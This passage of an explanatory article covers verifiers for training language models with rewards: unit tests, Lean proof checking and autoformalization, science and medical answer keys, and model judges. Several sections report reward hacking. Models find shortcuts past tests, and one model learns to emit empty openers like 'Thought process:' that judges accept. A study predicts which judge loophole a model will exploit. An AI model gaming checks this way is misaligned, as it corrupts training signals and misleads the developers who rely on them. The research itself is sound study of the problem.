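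Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that 34% would count as 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests still wouldn't have been merged. On average, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores.

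Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which ordinary tests don't try to measure. They rejected others for breaking unrelated code or failing to fix the reported bug, which shows that the tests were too weak. In either case, the rejected change earns the same reward of 1 as a change that a maintainer would merge, so training doesn't favor the better one.

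METR cautions that the models had one try and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after a review. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write tidier code. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than test scores. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

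METR's maintainers also reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but with so few cases, the true rate of such issues could be almost 20%. OpenAI also chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are the ones most likely to have unfair tests.

### The Qwen team's case against fixed checks

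*The Verification Horizon*, a paper from the Qwen team, argues that checking a program used to be easier than writing one, but that coding agents are reversing this. Any check measures only part of what the user wants. The more a model trains against a check, the better it gets at satisfying what the check measures, including in ways the user wouldn't want. The team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow" (the policy is the model in training).

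The team wants a verifier to be easy to run at scale, faithful to what the user wants and hard to exploit. It thinks existing checks meet at most two of these criteria. Tests are easy to run and fairly hard to exploit, but they check little of what the user wants. Model judges are also easy to run and check more, but a strong model can fool them. Expert review is too slow. The team tried a different design for each of four kinds of work.

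| Work | Verifier | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in repositories | Tests, a filter for faulty tasks and a monitor | Clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5% | Models find new shortcuts |
| Building web pages | A program that operates the page in a browser, and a model judge with a rubric | Score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 | Judges that see only code and screenshots reward longer code |
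| Everyday work with a coding assistant | Users' reactions in conversation | SWE-bench Verified score rose from 54.2% to 59.8% | Only 3.5% of reactions are positive |
| Writing a whole program from a description | An agent that writes and runs its own tests | Picked the best of up to four programs 67% of the time | The agent sometimes repairs the program before grading it |

User reactions reflect more of what the user wants than other signals do, because they come from the person who set the task. The team collected 125,528 sessions in which its company's engineers worked with a coding assistant. A model labelled each user reply as positive, neutral or negative, with "no, revert it", for example, counted as a rejection. About 20% were negative. Most of the rest were neutral, because satisfied people usually just move on to the next request. After training, the trained model was less likely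 to repeat work that users had rejected. Few fields outside software have so many recorded conversations between skilled workers and a model.

The fourth design shows that adding rules doesn't always make a verifier better. At first, the evaluating agent read the code without running it and passed programs that only looked right. Successive instructions to run tests, try the whole program and leave the code unchanged raised its success at picking the best program from 58% to 67%. A fifth version with more detailed rules lowered it to 60%, apparently because the agent couldn't follow them all.

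The experiments show that unaided tests stopped being reliable for one family of models on repository tasks, which is a narrower claim than the team makes. In the run without the monitor, the share of clean passes fell sharply late in training, while the overall pass rate could stay high. This is good evidence that developers have to keep revising the checks for this kind of work. The team's broader claim, about every fixed reward, rests mainly on the argument that a check always leaves something out.

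The team also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no single program can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. But a verifier only has to judge attempts at particular tasks, and it can reject anything it can't verify.

The argument is strongest where the check leaves out much of what people want, as when tests don't measure whether code is readable. It is much weaker for a contest problem whose answer is 204. A stronger model that can't look up the answer has no obvious way to exploit a program that compares whole numbers, except by reaching 204 through bad reasoning. Such a check does become uninformative as models improve, because they eventually solve every problem in the collection and builders have to find harder ones.

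## Translating mathematics into proofs a computer can check

Problem collections built on answer keys leave out mathematicians' main work, which is proving general claims, such as that there is no largest prime number.

People can grade proofs, but only slowly. OpenAI tried a model on ten research-level problems and reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. In June 2025, mathematician Terence Tao said of training models on olympiad proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." At ten minutes per attempt, an expert would need about 440 working years to grade the 5.3 million attempts from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

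The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes a way around the problem. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, and three former winners graded them. A model can therefore learn to write proofs without a proof checker, although OpenAI didn't disclose how it scored proofs in training. A proof checker is much stricter, and its workings are public.

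### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against the axioms, definitions and theorems it has already accepted. Most users build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems.

Lean's kernel can check a proof without comparing it to a known solution, so even open problems can serve as training tasks, which isn't possible when grading relies on an answer key.

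The verifier almost never accepts a bad proof if it also blocks a few simple tricks. It must check that the model proved the original statement and not an edited copy. It must also reject any proof that contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or that adds its own axioms, since a model could use an axiom to assume the conclusion. A program can do all of these checks. A bug in the kernel could still let a bad proof through, but rechecking proofs with an independently written kernel reduces that risk.

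False rejects are more common than false accepts. Lean rejects a proof with a gap that any mathematician could fill in a moment, so a model that finds the right approach gets no reward until it has written out every detail.

A proof can also pass the kernel's check when the theorem the model wrote differs from the one the user had in mind, as Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compilation*.

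### One claim and three translations

Take two non-negative whole numbers, a and b. Subtract b from a, add b again, and the result is a. Here are three attempts to write this claim in Lean:

```lean
theorem faithful (a b : ℕ) : (a : ℤ) - b + b = a := by sorry

theorem truncated (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a := by sorry

theorem vacuous (a b : ℕ) (h₁ : a < b) (h₂ : b < a) :
    a - b + b = a := by sorry
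```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and ℤ for the integers, which include negative numbers. The theorem `faithful` uses integer subtraction and has the same meaning as the English statement.

The statement called `truncated` looks closer to the English, but it is false. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 gives 0, and adding 5 gives 5 instead of 2. The same convention can also make a claim that is false in ordinary arithmetic, such as "a − b is never negative", true for Lean's natural numbers.

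The theorem `vacuous` assumes both that a is less than b and that b is less than a. No numbers satisfy both conditions, and anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of this theorem even if its conclusion were 1 = 2.

All three versions compile, which means that Lean can read them and their parts are compatible. Zhang and colleagues found similar errors in real translations. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation left out the condition that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix without one as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so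 people don't reliably agree about such errors either.

### From an English problem to a reward

Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a language like Lean, supplies a proof checker with tasks. A typical pipeline works as follows:

1. The builder picks a problem in ordinary language. If the problem asks for a number, the builder adds the known answer, because a proof checker needs a claim to prove. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, used a puzzle about schoolgirls who have seven left over when they line up in rows of eight. With the answer added, it becomes the claim that if n leaves remainder 7 on division by 8, it leaves remainder 3 on division by 4.
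2. A language model writes one or more candidate statements, each ending in `sorry`.
3. Lean tries to compile each candidate. If one fails, the software can send the error message back to the model for another try.
4. A faithfulness check compares each compiling statement with the original problem.
5. A prover, usually another language model combined with a search program, looks for a proof. It can look for a disproof at the same time.
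6. The kernel checks whatever the prover finds, and the prover earns a reward if the kernel accepts it.

Step 3 catches misspelt names and mismatched types, but the resulting repairs can change a statement's meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from university textbooks. Without Lean's error messages, 54 translations compiled and 45 of them passed the faithfulness check. With the messages, 203 compiled and 127 passed. The feedback nearly tripled the number that passed, but it also raised the number that compiled and failed the check from 9 to 76.

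Translations that needed many repair steps were often unfaithful. When the model had access to Lean's feedback, 82.9% of the translations it finished in one or two steps passed the faithfulness check, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24 steps. Hard statements probably take more steps, so the repairs may not be the cause, but a builder could still use the number of steps to decide which translations to inspect.

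### Checking that a translation is faithful

The oldest way to check a translation is to have a model turn the formal statement back into English, which a person or another model then compares with the original. Wu and colleagues found that Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, was much better in this direction. It turned 29 of 38 formal statements into more or less correct English, but translated only about a quarter of contest problems perfectly into the formal language. However, they judged the English leniently, assuming that a reader would supply obvious context. A model that recognises a famous theorem may also write out the usual version even when the formal one omits a condition, so the comparison would miss the error.

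A model judge can compare the English statement with the Lean statement directly. *FormalEvolve* (2026) includes the instructions for one such judge. The judge must identify the variables, their types and the conclusion in the English, find the matching parts in the Lean, and check the quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists") and the constraints, ignoring the proof.

Zhang and colleagues used two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and accepted a translation only if it compiled and both gave it at least 9 out of 10. An expert examined a random sample of 70 accepted translations and judged 67 faithful. Three people then reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and a majority judged 13 of them faithful. Using two strict judges therefore lets through few unfaithful translations but discards some faithful ones, which is a reasonable tradeoff for a builder with more problems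 than computing time.

The third method is an equivalence proof. If a trusted formal version of the problem exists, a prover can try to derive each version from the other. Any two true theorems trivially imply each other, because a prover can prove each one from scratch, so the check must also require each proof to use the statement it starts from. Zhang and colleagues applied a method of this kind, called BEq, to 183 pairs of translations that had passed their judges. It certified 113 as equivalent. The search ran out of time on the other 70, which doesn't show that the statements differ.

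Proving that two formal statements are equivalent does not show that either matches the original English. If the same misreading produced both, Lean will still confirm that they agree. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) therefore presents a method that chooses among a model's candidates by checking both which ones are logically equivalent to one another and how closely each one matches the original when translated back.

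### Provers from 2022 to 2026

Wu and colleagues were the first to show that machine-translated statements could improve a prover. They used Isabelle, an older proof checker, because its library already contained most of the mathematics used in school contests. Codex translated 3,908 contest problems, and 3,363 of the translations were well formed. A small prover attempted the well-formed ones, trained on the proofs it found, and tried again. It proved 782 theorems in the first round and 1,011 in the second. Its score on the test half of miniF2F, a set of contest problems that people translated by hand, rose from 29.9% to 35.2%.

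AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, applied the idea on a far larger scale. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm that had mastered chess and Go, and trains itself by proving statements in Lean. According to a press release from Nature Asia, it learned after automatically translating 80 million statements, about 24,000 times as many as Wu and colleagues had.

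At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together scored 28 points out of 42. Google DeepMind (2024) rated this as silver-medal level, one point short of gold. People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand and used machine translation only for training problems. A mistranslated training problem wastes some computing, but a mistranslated competition problem could have been easier than the original or led the system to fail.

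By 2026 the standard proof benchmarks were nearly useless for ranking the best provers. PutnamBench contains 672 problems in Lean from the Putnam competition for American university students. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), its leaderboard on 30 September 2026 listed five systems with reported proofs of all 672. The systems' developers submitted those results themselves, but anyone can rerun a Lean proof, so the claims are easier to check than most benchmark scores.

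These scores measure only proving, because PutnamBench and miniF2F provide statements that people have already written in formal language. A system could solve every problem and still be poor at translating an ordinary question into Lean. Zhang and colleagues tested two models built for proving, and their judges accepted only 4.6% of one model's translations and 6.2% of the other's. The models often started on a proof when instructed to write only a statement.

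### How often translations compile and how often they are faithful

The table lists the two rates separately. All the Lean rows use textbook statements from Zhang and colleagues' collection, and the Codex row uses school contest problems in Isabelle.

| Translator | Compiles | Faithful | Who judged faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (2022) | 86% | 25% | People, on 150 problems |
| GPT-5.2, one try | 23.8% | 19.8% | Two model judges |
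| GPT-5.2 with search, a drafting model and Lean's feedback | 87.2% | 57.7% | Two model judges |
| Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic | 90% | 80% | Three people, on 59 statements |
| GPT-6 Astra, one try | 94.3% | 83.3% | One model judge |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one try | 96.0% | 83.3% | One model judge |

Codex in 2022 and GPT-5.2 with tools had similar compile rates, but the share of translations that kept their meaning was more than twice as high for GPT-5.2, which was tested on harder mathematics. Comparing compile rates alone would miss this improvement.

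The 83.3% figures for the newest models are probably too low. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, with access to Lean for part of the work. They classed only 4 as translation errors and attributed most of the others to mistakes by GPT-5.2, which had given grades of 10 and 2 to essentially identical translations from the two models. For nine pairs that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, Lean proved the two statements equivalent, which is evidence that doesn't depend on any model's opinion.

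Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own work, and on cases that people had also labelled, its review missed about one error in six. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are on the public web, so both models may have seen the statements in training.

A judge's rejections become less reliable as translators improve, just as its acceptances do when correct attempts are rare. If a judge misclassifies 10% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% are unfaithful. A builder who upgrades the translator but keeps the old judge will eventually discard mostly good statements, perhaps especially those with unusual but valid phrasing.

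### Training on statements that are wrong

Wu and colleagues inspected 150 translations and found only 38 perfect, yet training on such translations improved their prover. If the sample was typical, about 980 of the 3,363 well-formed statements were faithful to the original contest problems. The prover proved 1,011 of the statements, so at that rate it must have learned partly from mistranslated problems.

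This works because the prover's reward doesn't depend on the English. The kernel has checked the proof, so the proof is valid whatever the statement was supposed to mean. In training with answer keys, a wrong stored answer rewards wrong work. A mistranslated theorem usually just gives the prover different work. What the prover gets from it depends on how the statement went wrong:

| The mistranslated statement | What happens in training |
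|---|---|
| True, and takes some work to prove | The prover gets useful practice |
| False | The prover can't succeed, so the attempts waste computing unless disproofs also earn a reward |
| Trivial | The prover soon passes every time, and the task stops providing a signal |
| Vacuous, with contradictory conditions | The prover earns rewards for spotting the contradiction |

Rewarding disproofs makes the false statements usable for training. There may be many of them, because dropping one condition is often enough to make a theorem false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A literal translation omits the condition that the set isn't empty, and a function on the empty set has no maximum. The prover can refute this version by giving the empty set as a counterexample, which is a small but real exercise.

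Vacuous statements are the most harmful type because they reward the prover for habitually checking the conditions for contradictions. Each check takes little compute, so the habit would do limited damage if such statements were rare. Builders can remove many of them by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from the conditions alone and dropping every statement where it succeeds.

The translator earns no reward for these errors. If it were rewarded whenever its output compiled, the easiest strategy would be to write something simple that always compiles. Zhang and colleagues found such outputs even without that reward, including statements that are always true and placeholders containing only `True`. Rewarding statements that the prover can prove would also encourage trivial outputs. A translator in training therefore needs a reward for faithfulness, and for most problems that means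 using a model as the judge, with all its usual weaknesses.

*MathForm* (2026), which trains a translator in this way, gives a model judge the same instructions for selecting training data, supplying part of the reward, and evaluating the finished translator. As with the Qwen team's monitor, the evaluation can't reveal the kinds of errors the judge missed in training. A separate judge for evaluation would help, and a sample graded by people would help more.

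Wrong statements also do harm when people reuse them. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap*, 19% of one leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis did not keep the original meaning. The paper warns that a theorem with a missing condition could enter a shared library, where later proofs would rely on it. Lean rejects proofs of false theorems, so the danger is from true theorems that prove less than their names or descriptions suggest.

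### Areas of mathematics and gaps in the library

A translator can write a statement easily only if the library already defines the concepts in it. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 12 of the 50 number theory problems involved a concept that Isabelle lacked, compared with none of the 50 algebra problems. In advanced mathematics, Codex also confused concepts that share a name in English. Asked to translate "An arbitrary product of compact spaces is compact", it used the product of numbers or sets instead of the product of topological spaces, which the library did contain.

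Being able to look up names in Mathlib and on the web raised GPT-5.2's share of faithful translations by 13.9 percentage points when the model got no error messages from Lean. When it did get error messages, search added only about 3 points, which could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues also compared four areas. Among translations that compiled with the help of Lean's feedback, their judges accepted 76.7% in complex analysis, 64.8% in topology, 64.0% in algebra and 58.7% in real analysis. Complex analysis had the highest rate even though its text was the only one for graduate students, so the differences don't follow the difficulty of the subjects. But only 19 of the 227 statements came from that text, and the ranking may change with a larger set.

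Provers are also weaker in some areas of mathematics than in others. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, but neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Combinatorics problems often describe a game or a pattern of moves in everyday words. To state one in Lean, the translator has to build a small model of the game, and any line of that model can misstate the problem.

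This difficulty is worse in research mathematics. A new paper may rest on definitions that Mathlib doesn't contain, so a translator has to write them before stating the theorem, and a mistake in any of them changes everything built on it. Textbook tests largely avoid this problem, and Zhang and colleagues told their translators not to invent definitions. Their success rates therefore probably overstate how well the same models would translate a current research paper.

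### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In 2026 formal proof became part of how AI companies present new mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, gave Lean proofs of ten results on long-standing open problems. In September the company claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop that solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, or about a fifth as long.

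On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. If each family settled one problem, the model settled about 9% of the problems.

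Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but most of the main results did not. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing a Retraction Watch interview, reports a company representative's estimate that about half of the results were published without full verification. The two figures don't quite match, perhaps because one covers only the main results and the other covers all of them.

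The warning proved justified within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others had taken from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some of them to repair proofs. Lean rejects the first step that depends on a wrong sign, which a human reader can easily miss in a long calculation.

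Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The same article reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

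A specialist can check a formalized result by reading only the theorem and its definitions in Lean. This can be much faster than weeks of refereeing, but the specialist must know both Lean and the field, because a misplaced condition in a new definition would result in a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The Lean proof also doesn't show whether the result is new or important, or explain how it works. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems, and a formal proof wouldn't have helped him much.

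## Questions with reference answers in science, medicine and finance

Few questions in chemistry, medicine or finance can be translated into formal logic and graded by a proof checker, which needs no stored answer. Many do have a short correct answer, such as a concentration, a diagnosis or a profit margin, so a program can grade them against an answer key, as in contest mathematics. But much of the material outside mathematics is multiple-choice, which rewards guessing, and many answers are words, which programs match poorly against a reference answer.

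### From source material to questions

Building such a collection usually takes five steps.

1. Mine existing questions. Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, had a language model extract questions and answers from 12,800 university textbooks. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, started from about 5 million items collected from the web, went back to the original pages and kept only questions with a human-written answer. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, collected 192,000 multiple-choice questions from medical examinations.
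2. Rewrite each question until it stands alone and has one short answer. An extracted question may refer to "the table above" or omit a quantity that the chapter gave earlier.
3. Remove what a model can simply recall or guess. Chen and colleagues dropped every question that three small models all answered correctly.
4. Check the stored answer. Ma and colleagues had a strong model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, attempt each question eight times. They dropped the question if all eight attempts failed or all eight succeeded.
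5. Choose a verifier. A program can compare numbers and option letters, while free wording usually needs a model judge.

Step 4 removes faulty questions, but it also throws away some sound ones that are merely hard.

Company filings and research papers need the most rewriting because they contain facts rather than questions. Suppose a company's annual report gives revenue of $480 million and operating income of $60 million. "What was the revenue?" tests only whether the model can find a number, and "How profitable was the company?" has many answers. "What was the operating margin, as a percentage to one decimal place, using the reported figures?" requires a calculation and has one answer, 12.5%. The question specifies "reported figures" because many companies also publish an adjusted profit that leaves out some costs, and a model could reasonably use that instead and get a different answer.

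Textbooks yield far more questions in some subjects than in others. As a result, Fan and colleagues' collection of textbook questions, which was meant to reduce the imbalance between fields, reproduced much of it. They found a question in over 60% of passages from mathematics books but in fewer than 10% of passages from any other subject. Mathematics supplied 12% of the books but 65% of the 651,840 finished questions, while economics supplied 1,296 questions, or 0.2%.

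The team also filtered out questions that paraphrased items in public benchmarks. This removed about a quarter of the questions in medicine, biology and economics, but only 4% in mathematics. Existing science collections also contained leaked benchmark questions. The team's filter flagged 164,000 in Nemotron-Science, whose makers had checked only for overlapping wording.

### When half the rewards are luck

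Suppose a model can solve 20% of a set of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest. On average it gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 of them right, so half of its rewards come from luck. In general, a model that can solve a share k of questions with m options scores k + (1 − k)/m, where the second term comes from luck.

| Options | Score of a model that knows 20% | Share of rewards from luck |
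|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | 36% | 44% |
| 10 | 28% | 29% |
| None (open answer) | 20% | Close to 0% |

Lucky guesses harm training more than one would expect from the 50% figure. A question the model knows gives GRPO no signal, while a guessed question gives one in about 90% of groups of eight attempts (1 − 0.75⁸). Nearly all the signal therefore comes from questions the model doesn't know, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky letter. The model consistently learns only which letter answers each question, which is memorisation.

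Real models have partial knowledge, so the problem is less severe than this. A model that can rule out two of four diagnoses has learned some medicine, and the reward partly reflects that.

Some multiple-choice questions can be rewritten as open questions. Chen and colleagues discarded questions that asked for the incorrect option or had several right answers, then had GPT-4o remove ambiguous ones and rewrite the rest, which left 40,000 of the original 192,000. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did the same for questions about images, but only where a model judged that the question still had a single answer without its options. In three collections, the multiple-choice share fell from 22–48% to 7–13%, so roughly seven in ten multiple-choice questions could be rewritten. The others need their options. For example, "Which of these is the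 best first treatment?" may have a better answer that isn't on the list.

Open questions are harder to guess than multiple-choice ones, but a verifier can misjudge the answers. One of Chen and colleagues' rewritten problems describes a man with an enlarged heart, an irregular heartbeat and a heart trace without P waves, the small bumps that normally come before each beat. The reference answer is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia". A model might answer "atrial fibrillation", which is a specific kind of supraventricular tachycardia and fits the trace. A strict verifier would reject that answer.

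Replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones graded by a judge is usually worthwhile. Blind guessing among four options has the same effect as a verifier that accepts 25% of wrong attempts. If a model knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest, half of its rewards are for answers it knew. A judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 3% of right ones would raise that share to 83%.

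Training on multiple-choice questions also teaches a narrower skill. Fan and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on Nemotron-Science, which they describe as entirely multiple-choice, and another on their own textbook questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the Nemotron-Science version scored 62.9% and the textbook version 55.5%. On SciBench, which requires calculated answers, they scored 23.4% and 44.1% respectively. Qwen's own general-purpose version of the model scored 43.0% on SciBench, so the multiple-choice training had left the model much worse at calculation. The two versions Fan and colleagues trained learned by copying worked solutions, without rewards, so rewards for lucky guesses can't explain the gap.

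### The leading collections compared

The table includes a 61,000-question subset of Ma and colleagues' collection. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this subset to train a model without a verifier in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*.

| Collection | Source | Size | Answer type | Verifier | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct-verified (Ma and colleagues) | Educational websites | About 230,000 | Numbers, expressions, options, short phrases | Small model judge | Qwen2.5-7B, base version | MMLU-Pro 47.7% → 58.9% |
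| Subset of the above (Zhou and colleagues) | Same | About 61,000 | Under seven tokens | None | Qwen3-8B, base version | MMLU-Pro 59.8% → 67.2% |
| MegaScience (Fan and colleagues) | Textbooks and two earlier collections | 1.26 million | Worked solutions | None, since the model copies solutions | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% against 58.8% for Qwen's own tuned version, average of 14 tests |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 problems (Chen and colleagues) | Medical examinations | 40,000 | Short open answers | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.4% → 63.9%, average of medical tests |
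| Three image collections (Yu and colleagues) | Open collections of image questions | 9,551 to 55,550 after filtering | Short answers plus further criteria | Program where possible, otherwise a model judge | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Up to 4.7 points, average of 15 tests |

The gains aren't comparable. Ma and colleagues began with a base model, which has only been through pretraining and often answers questions clumsily. Their model scored 11 points higher than that base model, but only 2 points higher than Qwen's own tuned version, which scored 57.0%. Chen and colleagues began with a tuned model and first trained it to copy successful reasoning, which raised the average to 59.8%. Reinforcement learning then added the last 4.1 points. Yu and colleagues reported the training checkpoint that scored best on the same 15 tests, which makes the result look better than it should.

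Testing conditions matter too. *RLPR* (2025), which also proposes training without a verifier, lists a General-Reasoner model at 55.4% on MMLU-Pro, while Ma and colleagues reported 58.9% for theirs and Zhou and colleagues measured 58.7%. Several differences between methods in this field are smaller than this gap of more than three points.

Ma and colleagues measured how much questions outside mathematics add by training one version of a model on their full collection and another on only its mathematics questions. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 58.9% on MMLU-Pro with the full set and 56.9% with mathematics alone, so mathematics accounted for about four-fifths of the gain from training. The broader questions mattered more on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines. There, the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 30.7% to 35.6% with mathematics alone and to 39.5% with the full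 set.

The same training also improved scores unequally across fields. A 4-billion-parameter model improved by 14 points on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro and by 12 points on business, the part closest to finance, but by only 3 on law.

### How accurately a model judge compares answers

Rule-based checkers fail much more often outside mathematics. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the reference answer to a physics question was "4.9 J", and the checker rejected a model's answer of "4.9 N·m", which is the same quantity. The checker accepted 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct.

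Ma and colleagues therefore trained a small judge of 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the question, the stored answer and the model's final answer, reasons briefly, and outputs true or false. It accepted 78.7% of the same answers. The advantage in training was much smaller. After 120 steps, the model trained with the judge scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, against 58.1% with the rule-based checker. A model can evidently still learn from a checker that rejects most right answers, probably because the numerical and multiple-choice questions continue to provide a signal.

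*VerifyBench* (2025) tested judges on science questions. When they saw only the final answer, the best one was right on 96% of chemistry answers, 94% of physics answers and 90% of biology answers. The biology figure is just below the 92% accuracy at which judges improved a model in Gupta and Joshi's review.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with a checking program, Math-Verify, on a public set of human-labelled answers of mixed types. GPT-4o judged 94% of the answers correctly, and Math-Verify judged 67% correctly. This makes the case for a model judge much stronger here than in pure mathematics, where most of a program's errors are easy to fix.

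### Empty answers that pass

Ma and colleagues' agreement figure covers only correct answers, so it doesn't measure how often their judge accepts wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers can be a serious problem, as Zhao and colleagues found when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" and then stop, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

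The team then gave ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges as answers to questions from five test sets, so every acceptance is an error. The last column of the table shows how well each judge agrees with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
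|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Ma and colleagues' judge | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge (7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted two-thirds of the empty answers. An accuracy test on ordinary answers can't reveal this flaw because those answers are rarely blank.

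To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues had a model write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments wrong, and added them to the judge's 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the fragments matched the ten test strings, so the judge had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. Such a list would be easy to get around. When the team searched for neighbours of "Thought process:", they found "mental process", which GPT-4o also accepted on 16% of school arithmetic problems.

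Other remedies worked only sometimes. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts cut Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Showing the judge only the two answers, without the question, cut Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On general questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two phrases mean the same thing, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

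Yu and colleagues instead have a language model extract the value from the response without seeing the reference answer, and a program then compares the two. The model can't copy the reference by mistake, and an empty response gives it nothing to extract. This method suits numbers, dates and lists, but a diagnosis with several names still needs a judge.

### Which flaw a model will find

Training may never uncover a flaw in a judge, because the model must produce an answer that exploits the flaw before the judge can reward it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tests a prediction made by multiplying, for each kind of empty answer, the rate at which the starting model produces it by the rate at which the judge accepts it. With 256 attempts per training step, an empty answer that the model writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards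 per step.

In the 12 main runs where the model exploited its judge, the first string it exploited was always the one with the highest product. The string with the highest acceptance rate was the first exploited in only 6 of those runs. Within the 300 steps, the model never learned to exploit a string that started below 1.9 expected rewards per step. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. In the three pairs of runs on hard questions, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy every time and one with 93.3% accuracy only once.

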